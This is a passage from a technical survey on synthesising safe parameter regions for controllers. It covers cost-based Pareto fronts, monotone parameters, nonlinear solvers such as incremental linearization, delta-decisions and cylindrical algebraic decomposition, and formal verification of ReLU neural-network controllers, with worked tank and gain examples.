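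An engineer who has both approximations also knows where to spend more computing time, which here is between −0.0375 and 0.1.

### Choosing a setting by cost

In the tank with an open pump stroke q, a higher threshold p keeps more water in reserve and a larger q means fewer pump starts. Safety requires p + q ≤ 9, so every setting with p + q = 9 and 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 is on the Pareto front, because raising either number means lowering the other. These settings are all on the border of the safe region, where any upward error in p or q makes them unsafe. It is sensible to give up a little performance for some distance from the border.

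Bittner and colleagues compute the Pareto front for parameters that are mostly yes-or-no choices, such as whether a spacecraft carries a certain sensor. The property is that the spacecraft detects a fault within a given delay. One cost is the total cost of the sensors and the other is the delay. The researchers compare three algorithms:

- **Valuations-first** computes the whole exact region by removing unsafe settings, and only then looks at costs. An interrupted run gives almost no information about which settings are safe.
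- **One-cost slicing** fixes one cost at its highest value, computes the safe settings at that cost and picks the best of them by the other cost. It then lowers the first cost and repeats.
- **Costs-first** never computes the region. It starts with the most expensive setting and uses IC3 to check cheaper ones individually.

Costs-first can stop early and return part of the Pareto front. Each successful check produces an inductive invariant, and the solver can identify which of the chosen sensors the proof needed. The algorithm then drops all the others at once, without another run of IC3. With a limit of one hour per problem, costs-first solved all 81 problems, one-cost slicing solved 49 and valuations-first solved 43. Without the step that drops unneeded sensors, costs-first solved only 48, so most of its advantage comes from reusing the invariant. Bittner and colleagues left real-valued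 parameters such as thresholds for future work.

### Monotone parameters

The method relies on *monotonicity*, meaning that adding a sensor to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so one check can give the answer for many settings.

The same idea speeds up box splitting. In the tank example, lowering p or q never makes a safe setting unsafe while 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 6. A box in this region is therefore safe exactly when the corner with its largest p and q is safe, and checking that corner requires a proof for only one fixed setting. This would even work for a gain k, because k·x is linear once k is fixed. However, the engineer has to establish the monotonicity separately. Safety is not monotone in p over its full range, since with q = 3 the tank is unsafe at p = 2, safe at 5 and unsafe again at 7.

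*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses monotonicity to speed up a related problem, computing the states from which some controller can keep a system safe. It stores only the border of this set instead of every cell in a grid, which makes the computation thousands of times faster than the standard method. Grids of more than a billion cells take about a tenth of a second. The result is a set of states, though, so it doesn't give safe parameter settings.

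In *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues use monotonicity to get a meaningful answer from an interrupted run. Their parameters represent which components of an aircraft system fail, and they look for the smallest combinations of faults that cause a hazard. They assume that an extra fault never prevents the hazard, so if faults 1 and 4 cause it in a system with ten possible faults, the algorithm removes all 256 combinations that contain both.

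The algorithm first finds all single faults that cause the hazard, then all pairs, and so on. Once it finishes a given size, every combination of that size that it has not removed is harmless. An interrupted run therefore leaves some combinations known to cause the hazard, some known to be harmless, and some undecided. If the engineers know how likely each fault is and the faults are independent, the first group gives a lower limit on the probability of the hazard and the second gives an upper limit.

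The tests covered 94 problems, with a limit of one hour each. A basic version of ParamIC3 that already removed larger combinations solved 56. Making the solver assume "no fault" wherever possible took about 20 lines of code and raised the total to 70. Adding the layers and reusing invariants between them raised it to 72.

The early answers matter most on the hardest family, a wheel-braking system with 261 possible faults, where the best version finished only 6 of 28 problems. In one unfinished problem, the lower and upper limits on the hazard's probability were 4.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 4.79 × 10⁻⁹ after four seconds. They agreed to five digits after 97 seconds and did not improve in the rest of the hour. In another, the limits still differed by a factor of more than a million at the end, although the upper limit was below 10⁻²¹.

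These limits hold only if the assumption behind them does. Bozzano and colleagues point out that in a circuit, a second inverted signal can cancel the first. An algorithm that removed every combination containing the first fault would also remove harmless ones.

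## Gains, sines and other terms that are not linear

A gain multiplies the state, so leaving it open takes the model out of linear arithmetic. The smallest example has one state variable and one gain. A deviation x grows by a fifth at every step, and the controller subtracts k·x from it:

- start: −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5
- step: x′ = 1.2x − k·x
- safety: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

When k = 1, the step is x′ = 0.2x, and any of the earlier methods can prove it safe. But ParamIC3's implementation can't handle the model when k is left as a parameter.

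A version that accepted products would never finish, for the same reason as in the drift example. Each step multiplies x by 1.2 − k, so a counterexample of n steps exists only if 0.5·|1.2 − k|ⁿ is greater than 1. One-step counterexamples remove gains below −0.8 and above 3.2, and ten-step counterexamples remove gains below about 0.128 and above about 2.272. As n grows, these bounds approach 0.2 and 2.2 but never reach them.

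### Checking only the end points

The way out is to fix the invariant first, here −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and ask which gains preserve it. For any given k, x′ is a straight-line function of x, so its largest and smallest values on the interval occur at the ends. At x = 1 the next value is 1.2 − k, and at x = −1 it is k − 1.2. Both lie between −1 and 1 exactly when

0.2 ≤ k ≤ 2.2.

The check needs no quantifier elimination because two cases replace "for all x". Both are linear in k because x is a fixed number in each. The region is also exact. With any gain outside it, each step multiplies x by a factor with absolute value greater than 1, so a run starting at 0.5 eventually leaves the safe range.

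The same method works for any fixed convex polytope, which is a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a box. The step must be affine in the state, meaning that each new state variable is a sum of the current ones multiplied by coefficients, plus a constant. The coefficients and constants must be linear in the parameters. An affine step sends each point of the polytope to a weighted average of the corners' new positions, so if every corner stays inside, every other point does too. Each pair of a corner and a side gives one linear inequality in the parameters. A box with four state variables has 16 corners and 8 sides, which gives 128 inequalities. With ten state variables, there are 20,480.

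A disturbance adds more corners to check. If x′ also includes a term d between −0.1 and 0.1, the condition must hold at both extremes of d, which shrinks the region to 0.3 ≤ k ≤ 2.1.

The corners must not depend on the parameters. If the controller applies its gain k only when x is below an open threshold p, one of the points to check is x = p, which introduces the nonlinear term k·p. A ReLU network with open weights has the same problem, because its switching points move with the weights.

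The choice of polytope decides how much of the safe region the trick finds. Suppose a cart at position x with speed v moves by half its speed in each step, and the controller then sets the speed to −k·x:

x′ = x + 0.5v, v′ = −k·x.

Both quantities start within 0.5 of zero and must stay within 1. The box |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 is not invariant for any gain, because its corner (1, 1) leads to x′ = 1.5. Adding the condition |x + 0.5v| ≤ 1 cuts off that corner and the opposite one, leaving a polytope with six corners. Checking those corners shows that the polytope is invariant for 0 ≤ k ≤ 1. This range is an inner approximation of the safe gains. The gain 1.2 is also safe, but proving it requires another shape.

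*Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) applies the idea to the gain instead of the state. Its closed loop is affine in the gain, so conditions that hold at both ends of a gain interval guarantee stability for every gain in between. A stable system returns to its resting point, but it may exceed given limits on the way there.

### Replacing products with linear lemmas

The end-point trick requires the engineer to supply the invariant. IC3 finds invariants by itself, but it works badly with solvers for nonlinear formulas. Cimatti and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey that IC3 sends the solver many satisfiable queries, relies on it to reuse work from one query to the next, and needs interpolants or quantifier elimination. Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic rarely provide all of this at an acceptable speed.

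k-induction asks less of the solver, but it has the same weakness as in the linear case. It can't prove z ≥ x + y, for example, in a system where x and y start at 2 or more and grow by 1 at every step, while z is always x·y.

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA*, keep the linear version of IC3 and teach it about multiplication only as needed. Their method is called *incremental linearization*. On the gain model, with k restricted to a candidate region, it works as follows:

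1. Replace k·x with f(k, x), where f is an *uninterpreted function*. The solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Products with a constant, such as 1.2x, stay as they are.
2. Add basic facts about multiplication, for example that f(k, x) is zero exactly when k or x is zero, and positive when both have the same sign.
3. Run IC3 with implicit abstraction on this model. If it proves the property, the original system is safe, because true multiplication is one of the functions that f could be.
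4. If IC3 finds a counterexample, look for a run of the same length in which every product has its correct value. If there is one, the property is false.
5. Otherwise, add lemmas that exclude the wrong values, and go back to step 3.

Suppose the candidate region is 0.2 ≤ k ≤ 2.2. The solver might pick k = 1, x = 0.5 and f(k, x) = 3, which takes x to −2.4. The correct product is 0.5. To exclude the wrong value, the method adds a *tangent lemma*, based on the flat plane that touches the curved surface of k·x at this point. The lemma follows from the identity

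k·x = 0.5k + x − 0.5 + (k − 1)(x − 0.5).

The first three terms on the right form the plane. The last term is the error, and its sign depends only on whether k is above 1 and x above 0.5. This gives four linear statements about f:

- If k = 1, then f = x.
- If x = 0.5, then f = 0.5k.
- If k and x are both above these values, or both below them, then f > 0.5k + x − 0.5.
- If one is above and the other below, then f < 0.5k + x − 0.5.

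The first statement forces f to be 0.5 at the bad point, so x′ becomes 0.1. But at k = 2 and x = 1, the lemma only requires f to exceed 1.5, so the solver could still set f to 50. Adding lemmas one at a time can go on forever if each one tightens the wrong bound. The method therefore adds tangent lemmas at extra points, chosen to bound f above and below over the whole range covered so far. It also uses monotonicity lemmas, which state that a product can't grow in magnitude when both factors shrink in magnitude.

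Four tangent lemmas are enough for the gain model, one at each corner of the range, where k is 0.2 or 2.2 and x is −1 or 1. The lemma at k = 0.2, x = −1 implies x′ ≤ x + k − 0.2, and the one at k = 2.2, x = 1 implies x′ ≤ 2.2 − x − k. These two upper bounds add up to 2, so the smaller one is at most 1, and therefore x′ ≤ 1. The other two corners give x′ ≥ −1 in the same way. Linear arithmetic is then enough to prove that −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant for the whole region.

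The method finds lemmas while checking a particular run, but IC3 needs them for every run. So the method adds lemmas about only the first state to the start formula and the others to the step formula. Before adding them, it discards any it did not need to rule out the counterexample, because extra lemmas slow IC3 down.

Step 4 is the weak point, because a solver that picks values for k, x and f separately will almost never get a correct product. Cimatti and colleagues therefore fix one factor of each product at the value the solver chose. If k is fixed at 1, for example, the product is x, and the linear solver can search all values of x at once. This finds many real counterexamples, but not all.

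They tested the method on 114 systems, with an hour for each:

| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| incremental linearization with IC3 | 60 | 15 |
| iSAT3, a solver based on intervals, with its recommended settings | 48 | 2 |
| IC3 with a few fixed facts about products | 37 | 0 |
| k-induction with Z3's nonlinear solver | 22 | 25 |
| bounded model checking with Z3's nonlinear solver | 0 | 26 |

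Nine of the 60 proofs could not be found by any other tool. Bounded model checking is again the better choice for finding violations, this time with a nonlinear solver. Cimatti and colleagues suggest two reasons for the success on safe systems. Many industrial models are mostly linear, with products in a small part of the system. Also, even a strongly nonlinear system may have an invariant with flat sides, as the gain model does. The tests checked single properties of given models and did not compute parameter regions.

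### Answers up to a tolerance

dReal, the solver that Verdier and colleagues used for their brake controller, accepts products, sines and exponentials directly. It divides the space of all variables into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to discard those that cannot contain a solution. Because such a search might never settle a borderline case, dReal answers a slightly easier question, known as a *delta-decision*.

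The user chooses a small tolerance δ. *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using Delta-Decisions* (2014) defines the *δ-weakening* of a formula as the result of replacing each condition t > 0 with t > −δ, and each t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ. dReal then returns one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. This is an ordinary proof.
- "Delta-satisfiable" means that the weakened formula has a solution. The original may or may not have one.

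To check the gains with dReal, ask for an exception to the step condition:

0.2 ≤ k ≤ 2.2 ∧ |x| ≤ 1 ∧ |(1.2 − k)·x| > 1.

No values satisfy this. With δ = 0.001, the last condition becomes "greater than 0.999", and k = 2.2 with x = 1 satisfies it. Both answers are therefore correct, and dReal can return either in such cases, as *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) notes. If the query covers only 0.21 ≤ k ≤ 2.19, the left-hand side of the last condition stays below 0.993 even after weakening. dReal must then return "unsatisfiable", which proves those gains safe. The tolerance therefore leaves unproven a thin strip along the border of the region, where an engineer would rarely want to operate.

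*MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) found that delta-satisfiable formulas often have no solution. Of 2,512 formulas, dReal with δ = 0.001 reported 558 as delta-satisfiable, and the paper's own solver proved that 226 of those had no solution. Running dReal with a tolerance a million times smaller made little difference to its results. A delta-satisfiable answer is still useful as a hint. The 2020 work on genetic programming takes states from the box that dReal returns and uses them as counterexamples, even though some of them only come close to a violation.

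*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) shows that, for a wide range of nonlinear hybrid systems, an algorithm can always decide, up to a tolerance, whether the system reaches a given set within a bounded number of steps. A guarantee for runs of any length still needs an invariant, as in the query above.

### PID gains for an artificial pancreas

The most common controllers with gains are *PID controllers*, which add three terms proportional, respectively, to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. Their only parameters are the three gains K_p, K_i and K_d. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues, 2017) used ProbReach, a tool built on delta-decisions, to search for gains for a device that doses insulin automatically.

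Their patient model has eight state variables and nonlinear differential equations. The patient eats three meals in a day, with random sizes and intervals between them. Blood glucose must stay between 4 and 16 mmol/L. Because the meals are random, each setting has a probability of violating these limits rather than being simply safe or unsafe.

ProbReach has a formal method and a statistical method. The formal method splits the space of gains into boxes and computes guaranteed limits on the probability for each box, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The statistical method samples both settings and runs, and returns a single setting with a confidence interval. Shmarov and colleagues used the statistical method for the gains, so their result is not a proven region. The search took between 26 and 44 hours of processor time for each controller.

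With a constant insulin dose and no PID controller, the probability of a violation was at least 97%. The best controller reduced it to between 20% and 25%, at 99% confidence. In 1,000 simulated days, the controllers broke the limits on 17% to 22% of days, but only briefly, and glucose was never too low.

Shmarov and colleagues used the formal method to prove a safe region for meal size rather than for the gains. With the gains fixed, they proved that glucose stays within the limits for 12 hours if the first meal contains up to about 88 grams of carbohydrate. With the constant dose alone, the maximum is about 69 grams. The second meal of the day averages 90 grams in their model, which explains most of the remaining violations.

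These controllers act continuously, but real devices act at intervals. Shmarov and colleagues found digital control impractical to analyse with their method because every control step adds a transition and lengthens the formula. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) addresses digital control and reduces computation by using a quick test to discard unstable candidates before the slower analysis.

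### Exact answers for polynomials

Polynomial formulas can be decided without a tolerance. *Cylindrical algebraic decomposition* (CAD) divides the space of all variables into finitely many cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Testing one point from each cell therefore shows whether the formula holds throughout that cell.

For the gain model, the formula to decide is "for all x, if |x| ≤ 1 then |(1.2 − k)·x| ≤ 1". It has four boundary curves: the lines x = 1 and x = −1, and the curves on which (1.2 − k)·x equals 1 or −1. CAD looks for the values of k at which these curves meet or change their number. They meet at k = 0.2 and k = 2.2, and at k = 1.2 two of them disappear, because the factor 1.2 − k is zero there. The three values split the k axis into seven cells:

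| Cell | Test value of k | Holds for all x? |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0 | no, x = 1 leads to 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| between 0.2 and 1.2 | 1 | yes |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| between 1.2 and 2.2 | 2 | yes |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | yes |
| above 2.2 | 3 | no, x = 1 leads to −1.8 |

Joining the cells marked "yes" gives 0.2 ≤ k ≤ 2.2. This is full quantifier elimination. In principle it works for any polynomials and any number of variables, but in practice its doubly exponential running time restricts it to small problems. The controller with 65 weights from the first section is far too large for it.

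Modern solvers avoid building all the cells. *clauseSMT* (Wang, 2024) describes NLSAT, the method inside Z3. NLSAT picks a number for one variable at a time and computes which values remain possible for the next. When none remain, it uses CAD only around the failed choice and learns a lemma that excludes the surrounding cell. For example, if it tries k = 1 when searching for a violation in the gain model, it finds that x would have to exceed 5, and can then exclude all gains between 0.2 and 1.2 at once.

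NLSAT can go wrong on a condition of the form "A or B" because it commits to one alternative before checking whether the other conditions allow it. Wang's solver first computes the values that satisfy at least one alternative of every condition, then picks from those. It is built on Z3 and solved more of the satisfiable problems in the SMT-LIB collection than Z3, cvc5 or Yices2.

Such solvers decide whether a formula has a solution, but they do not return the set of all safe gains. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) splits the parameter space to compute inner and outer approximations of the solution set for formulas with "for all" and "there exists". It lists controller synthesis as future work.

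### Sines and exponentials

Models of systems that swing or turn contain sines, and with sines an exact answer is no longer guaranteed to be computable. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues note that formulas with addition, multiplication and sine are undecidable even with a single variable. With several variables, a formula can use sine to single out the whole numbers, because sine is zero exactly at the whole multiples of π. The problem is then undecidable because no algorithm can solve all polynomial equations in whole numbers. For the exponential function, a decision method is known only if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. Quantifier elimination is therefore not available in general beyond polynomials.

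Individual problems can still be easy. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) extends the lemma method to these functions. Where a curve bends downwards, as sine does between 0 and π, a tangent line stays above it, and a *secant*, which joins two points of the curve, stays below it between those points.

Suppose x is the angle of a leaning pole and gravity pushes it further over:

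x′ = x + 0.2·sin x − k·x,

with the same starting range and limits as before. For x between 0 and 1, the tangent at 0 gives sin x ≤ x, and a secant from 0 to 1 gives sin x ≥ 0.84x. So x′ is between (1.168 − k)·x and (1.2 − k)·x. Checking the end points of −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 gives 0.2 ≤ k ≤ 2.168, and negative angles give the same result by symmetry. Adding the tangent at x = 1 lowers the first limit to about 0.169.

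The invariant |x| ≤ 0.5 also proves the gains from 0.192 to 2.191 safe. The union of the two regions, from 0.169 to 2.191, is exact up to rounding.

The number 0.84 in the secant must be chosen carefully, because the sine of 1 is irrational and a linear solver works with fractions. Cimatti and colleagues use Taylor polynomials to compute fractions that are certain to lie above or below the true value. At x = 1, for example, 1 − 1/6 = 0.833… is too low and 1 − 1/6 + 1/120 = 0.841666… is too high, and further terms narrow the gap. To confirm that a formula has a solution, they show that it holds for every value the sine could take between such bounds.

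Gallego-Hernández and colleagues use nonlinear lemmas instead of linear ones. Their solver, an extension of Yices2, replaces each sine or exponential with a new variable and passes the rest to an exact polynomial solver. When the value chosen for a sine is wrong, the extended solver adds Taylor polynomials as bounds on the sine. No polynomial stays above the exponential function everywhere, so the solver uses quotients of polynomials for that upper bound.

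With δ = 0.001 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula, the new solver found 101 of the 2,512 formulas satisfiable and 954 unsatisfiable. It classified another 230 as delta-satisfiable, applying the tolerance only to conditions that contain a sine or an exponential, and left nearly half of the formulas unsolved. dReal proved 643 unsatisfiable. MathSAT, which uses the straight lemmas, was much slower at first but came within 44 of the new solver's unsatisfiable results by the time limit. Curved lemmas seem to settle problems faster, but straight ones may scale better.

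### Which steps of region synthesis remain

ParamIC3 proves the remaining settings safe, finds violations, and turns each violation into a set of unsafe settings. Nonlinear terms hamper the last step most, because it is quantifier elimination.

| Method | Proving a region safe | Finding a violation | Removing a set of unsafe settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| end points of a fixed polytope | yes, and it computes the region | no | no |
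| incremental linearization | yes, for a given region | often | box by box |
| delta-decisions | yes, except near the border | candidates to replay | box by box |
| exact polynomial methods | yes, for small problems | yes | yes, at high cost |
| solvers for sine and exponential | if they finish | sometimes | box by box |

Running ParamIC3 on a linearized model would give only an inner approximation of the exact safe region. The function f allows runs that the real system doesn't have, so a counterexample might remove safe gains. The remaining gains would still be safe, because the linearized model also contains every real run.

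The entry "box by box" refers to a method that removes unsafe settings using only a satisfiability solver. The method fixes one starting state and, if the model has disturbances, one sequence of them, so that each setting produces a single run. The solver then checks whether any setting in a box keeps its run within the limits for n steps. If the result is "unsatisfiable", every setting in the box is unsafe.

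In the gain model, if x starts at 0.5 and k is in the box 3.3 ≤ k ≤ 4, the first step takes x to a value between −1.4 and −1.05, so every gain in the box fails at that step. Gains closer to the border take more steps to fail. At k = 2.3, the run from 0.5 takes eight steps to leave the safe range, so the query contains a polynomial of degree eight.

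## A neural network in the loop

A neural network can be part of the closed loop as the controller, a model of the plant, or both. As an earlier section showed, linear real arithmetic can express a ReLU network with fixed weights but not one with open weights. It can't express smooth activations such as tanh either.

Take a small ReLU network that controls the tank:

u = ReLU(6 − x) − ReLU(x − 4), x′ = x + u.

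A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, so the closed loop has three cases:

| Level x | ReLU(6 − x) | ReLU(x − 4) | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | on | off | 6 |
| 4 to 6 | on | on | 10 − x |
| 6 to 9 | off | on | 4 |

Every next level is between 4 and 6, so 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is an inductive invariant and the controller is safe.

### Patterns and pieces

Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, but only three occur here, because no level is both below 4 and above 6. In general, n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns, while the number of linear pieces also depends on how many inputs the network has.

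A layer of 32 ReLUs has 2³² possible on/off patterns, or about 4.3 billion. If the layer has two inputs, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the input plane. Each new line adds one piece to the plane, plus one more for every line it crosses, so the 32 lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, where 496 is the number of pairs of lines.

Unrolling the closed loop over two steps puts two copies of the network into the query, which gives 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the plant is linear, each of the 529 pieces from the first step splits into at most 529 pieces in the second, for a total of at most 279,841 pieces. A solver that tries every pattern therefore does far more work than necessary.

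This advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A layer of 48 ReLUs with 30 inputs, the size of a controller discussed below, can have pieces for up to 97% of its 2⁴⁸ patterns. Limits on the inputs then matter more than geometry, because a ReLU that stays on for every allowed input needs no case split.

One network in *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) has 22 ReLUs in two layers and therefore about 4.2 million on/off patterns, but only 32 of them occur in the region of interest. A tree search finds these 32 by taking the ReLUs one at a time. For each ReLU, it solves two small linear problems to check whether "on" and "off" are both possible given the choices so far. If only one is possible, the tree doesn't branch.

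### Splitting ReLUs only when necessary

An ordinary SMT encoding writes each ReLU as two possible cases, on or off, from the start. Kuper, Katz and colleagues report in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that this limited SMT solvers to toy networks with fewer than ten neurons until shortly before they wrote. Their solver *Reluplex* instead adds ReLU to linear arithmetic as its own condition and splits it into those cases only when the proof needs it, a technique called lazy splitting.

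The tank network shows what this saves. Let a be the output of ReLU(6 − x) and b the output of ReLU(x − 4). For levels from 1 to 9, the following inequalities hold whether the ReLUs are on or off:

- a ≥ 0, a ≥ 6 − x and a ≤ 5(9 − x)/8
- b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 4 and b ≤ 5(x − 1)/8

The upper limits are straight lines that join each ReLU's values at x = 1 and x = 9. Together, these inequalities place the next level x + a − b between 2.875 and 7.125. This proves the step condition for 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 without splitting either ReLU.

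Proving a tighter bound may require the solver to split a ReLU into its on and off cases. To prove that the next level never exceeds 6, for example, it can split ReLU(6 − x). If this ReLU is on, a is 6 − x and the next level is 6 − b, which is at most 6. If it is off, a is 0 and the next level is x − b, which is at most 4. The proof doesn't need to split the other ReLU, so it covers two cases instead of four.

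Reluplex could verify networks about ten times as large as earlier solvers, including one for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. Kuper and colleagues also observed that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. Even with lazy splitting, the time can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs because, as Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT*, verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even without a plant.

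### Which steps of the proof get stuck

Four kinds of network cause trouble at different steps of IC3 and ParamIC3:

| Network | One-step query | Predecessors | Generalisation | Projection onto parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU controller, fixed weights | linear, with many cases | one piece at a time | many network queries | linear for offsets and biases |
| smooth activations | needs bounds or a tolerance | may include false ones | weaker with loose bounds | may remove safe settings |
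| network as the plant | two networks per query | depend on the error band | weaker with a wide band | may remove safe settings |
| free weights | products of unknowns | polynomial | needs a nonlinear solver | too costly beyond tiny networks |

When the controller is a ReLU network with fixed weights and the solver finds a state that leads to a violation, that state also determines which ReLUs are on. For that pattern the network is a linear formula, so IC3 can write the next state in terms of the current one and compute a whole set of predecessors. If the network has several layers, the conditions for the pattern also include hidden values, which have to be eliminated. Abate and colleagues, who need the same calculation for the pieces in their own method, give a polynomial-time alternative to Fourier-Motzkin elimination that carries the conditions backwards through the layers.

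The result covers only one linear piece, and the full set of predecessors may span hundreds. Generalisation is supposed to merge these pieces, but describing one piece of the 32-ReLU network can take 32 conditions, and each attempt to drop a condition requires another query that contains the network. Generalisation is therefore likely to be the bottleneck, which may explain why the tools described below use methods other than IC3.

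Projection still works if the parameters are offsets or biases. Suppose the 6 in the tank network is an open bias c, so that u = ReLU(c − x) − ReLU(x − 4). With both ReLUs on, the next level is c − x + 4, and an initial level overflows if

4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ x < c − 5.

Eliminating x gives c > 9, which ParamIC3 removes. The constraint 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is an inductive invariant for every c ≤ 9, so this single removal leaves the exact region.

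Open biases also make more patterns possible. If c is 2, both ReLUs are off at level 3, which never happens when c is 6. If all 32 biases of a layer can vary widely, any of the 2³² patterns can occur, and the limit of 529 pieces no longer applies.

**Smooth activations.** Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid contain exponentials, so the one-step query already falls outside linear arithmetic. The solver can answer it up to a tolerance, as dReal does, or replace each curve with straight-line bounds. These bounds are loose when they use few line segments. For example, Sidrane and colleagues show an upper bound with two segments on each side of zero that exceeds tanh by up to about 0.13.

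As with the linearized models of the previous section, a safety proof based on such bounds is valid, but ParamIC3 could remove safe settings. In 2018, Kuper and colleagues reported that verification attempts scaled far worse for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks.

**A network as the plant.** If the controller and the plant model each have 32 ReLUs, a single step has 2⁶⁴ possible activation patterns. The larger problem is that the plant network only approximates the real plant. Sidrane and colleagues stress that finding no counterexample in a model fitted to data proves nothing about the original system. The model therefore needs an error band, like the one VELM adds to its learned formulas. But a counterexample may depend on an error within that band that the real plant never makes, so the search can again remove safe parameters.

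**Free weights.** Because the one-step query contains products of unknowns, projection requires quantifier elimination over polynomials.

The last layer is an exception if all the others are fixed, because its weights don't affect where the ReLUs switch. Let v be such a weight in u = v·ReLU(6 − x) − ReLU(x − 4), and take 4 ≤ x ≤ 9 as the invariant. The end-point check from the previous section works here if it includes the switching points, so we only need to check levels 4, 6 and 9. The next levels are 4 + 2v, 4 and 4, which are all in range exactly when 0 ≤ v ≤ 2.5. This region is exact because a larger v makes the tank overflow from level 4, and a negative v makes it drain further at every step until the level falls below 1.

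The method extends to 32 ReLUs on two state variables if the plant is linear and the invariant is a box. The points to check are the crossings of two switching lines (at most 496), the places where a line meets the edge of the box (at most 64), and the 4 corners. Each of these points, at most 564, gives one linear inequality per side of the box, for at most 2,256 inequalities. Together, the inequalities describe a region for all the last layer's weights at once, without quantifier elimination. The next section covers parameter boxes in which every weight of the network can vary.

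### Proofs for runs of any length

Marzari and colleagues' 2026 table of tools lists only one formal method that covers more than a single decision. However, three earlier projects proved properties of fixed networks over runs of unlimited length.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented whiRL 2.0, which applies k-induction to networks. It alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k until one of them produces a result or time runs out. It sends the queries to Marabou, a verifier that extends Reluplex.

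The main example is Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three measurements from each of the last ten time steps. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs, and its output raises or lowers the sending rate. The state of the closed loop is this window of measurements, which moves forward by one time step after each decision.

One property is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. To check this kind of property, the solver searches for a run of k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora does not raise its rate. If no such run exists, Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every k steps for as long as conditions stay excellent.

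| Property | k | Copies of ReLUs in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent conditions eventually lead to a higher rate | 2 | 96 | a few seconds |
| poor conditions eventually lead to a lower rate | 5 | 240 | about 4.5 hours |

Both proofs ran on a desktop computer, and the earlier version of the tool could not complete either. The increase in time shows how much each extra copy of the network can slow a proof. Aurora is also an unusually convenient system, because consecutive states share nine tenths of their measurements and the query needs no equations of motion. These times are therefore weak evidence of how long proofs for tanks or carts would take.

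A second example is Pensieve, a video streamer that chooses the resolution of the next piece of a video. With k = 1, whiRL proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve reduces the resolution before the end of the download when conditions are poor. The proof covers only download times between 4 and 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second.

whiRL 2.0 also searches for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user fixes the range of the inputs, and the tool bisects the range of the output until it finds a limit that the network can't cross. For example, it found how far Aurora might wrongly lower its rate under excellent conditions. The search takes seconds, but the result is a bound on one decision and not an inductive invariant of the closed loop.

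Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Their searches showed that, under poor conditions, some copies failed depending on the ratio between the largest and smallest measurements, and others depending on the measurements' absolute size. A proof for one set of weights therefore gives little assurance about a retrained set, even if it performs equally well. The proofs also depend on correct formulas, and a later section describes an encoding error in whiRL.

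Bacci and colleagues used a different method in 2021. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes their method as the first to prove that a neural policy keeps a dynamical system in a safe region for unlimited time. It uses *template polyhedra*, shapes whose sides have fixed directions but adjustable positions. An optimiser computes how far the system can move in each direction, with the ReLUs encoded exactly. If no step from inside the resulting shape leads outside it, the shape is an inductive invariant.

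For the tank network, the simplest template is an interval. The starting interval is 4 ≤ x ≤ 6, and the lowest and highest next levels are also 4 and 6, so the search ends after one step. Bacci and colleagues' method also accepts nonlinear plants, including ones with sines and exponentials. Gross and Spieker caution that the method scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

Vinzent and colleagues adapted predicate abstraction to neural policies in 2022. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method computes which abstract states the system can visit under the policy and checks that none of them is unsafe. The predicates x < 4 and x > 6 divide the tank's safe levels into three bands. For each band, the solver checks which bands the network can move the tank to next. Every band leads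 only to the middle one, where the tank starts, so the tank stays there forever.

On planning problems, this method outperformed predicate abstraction that ignored the policy, and it was more widely applicable than bounded model checking. However, the user has to supply the predicates, whereas IC3ia finds its own. Most of the method's optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

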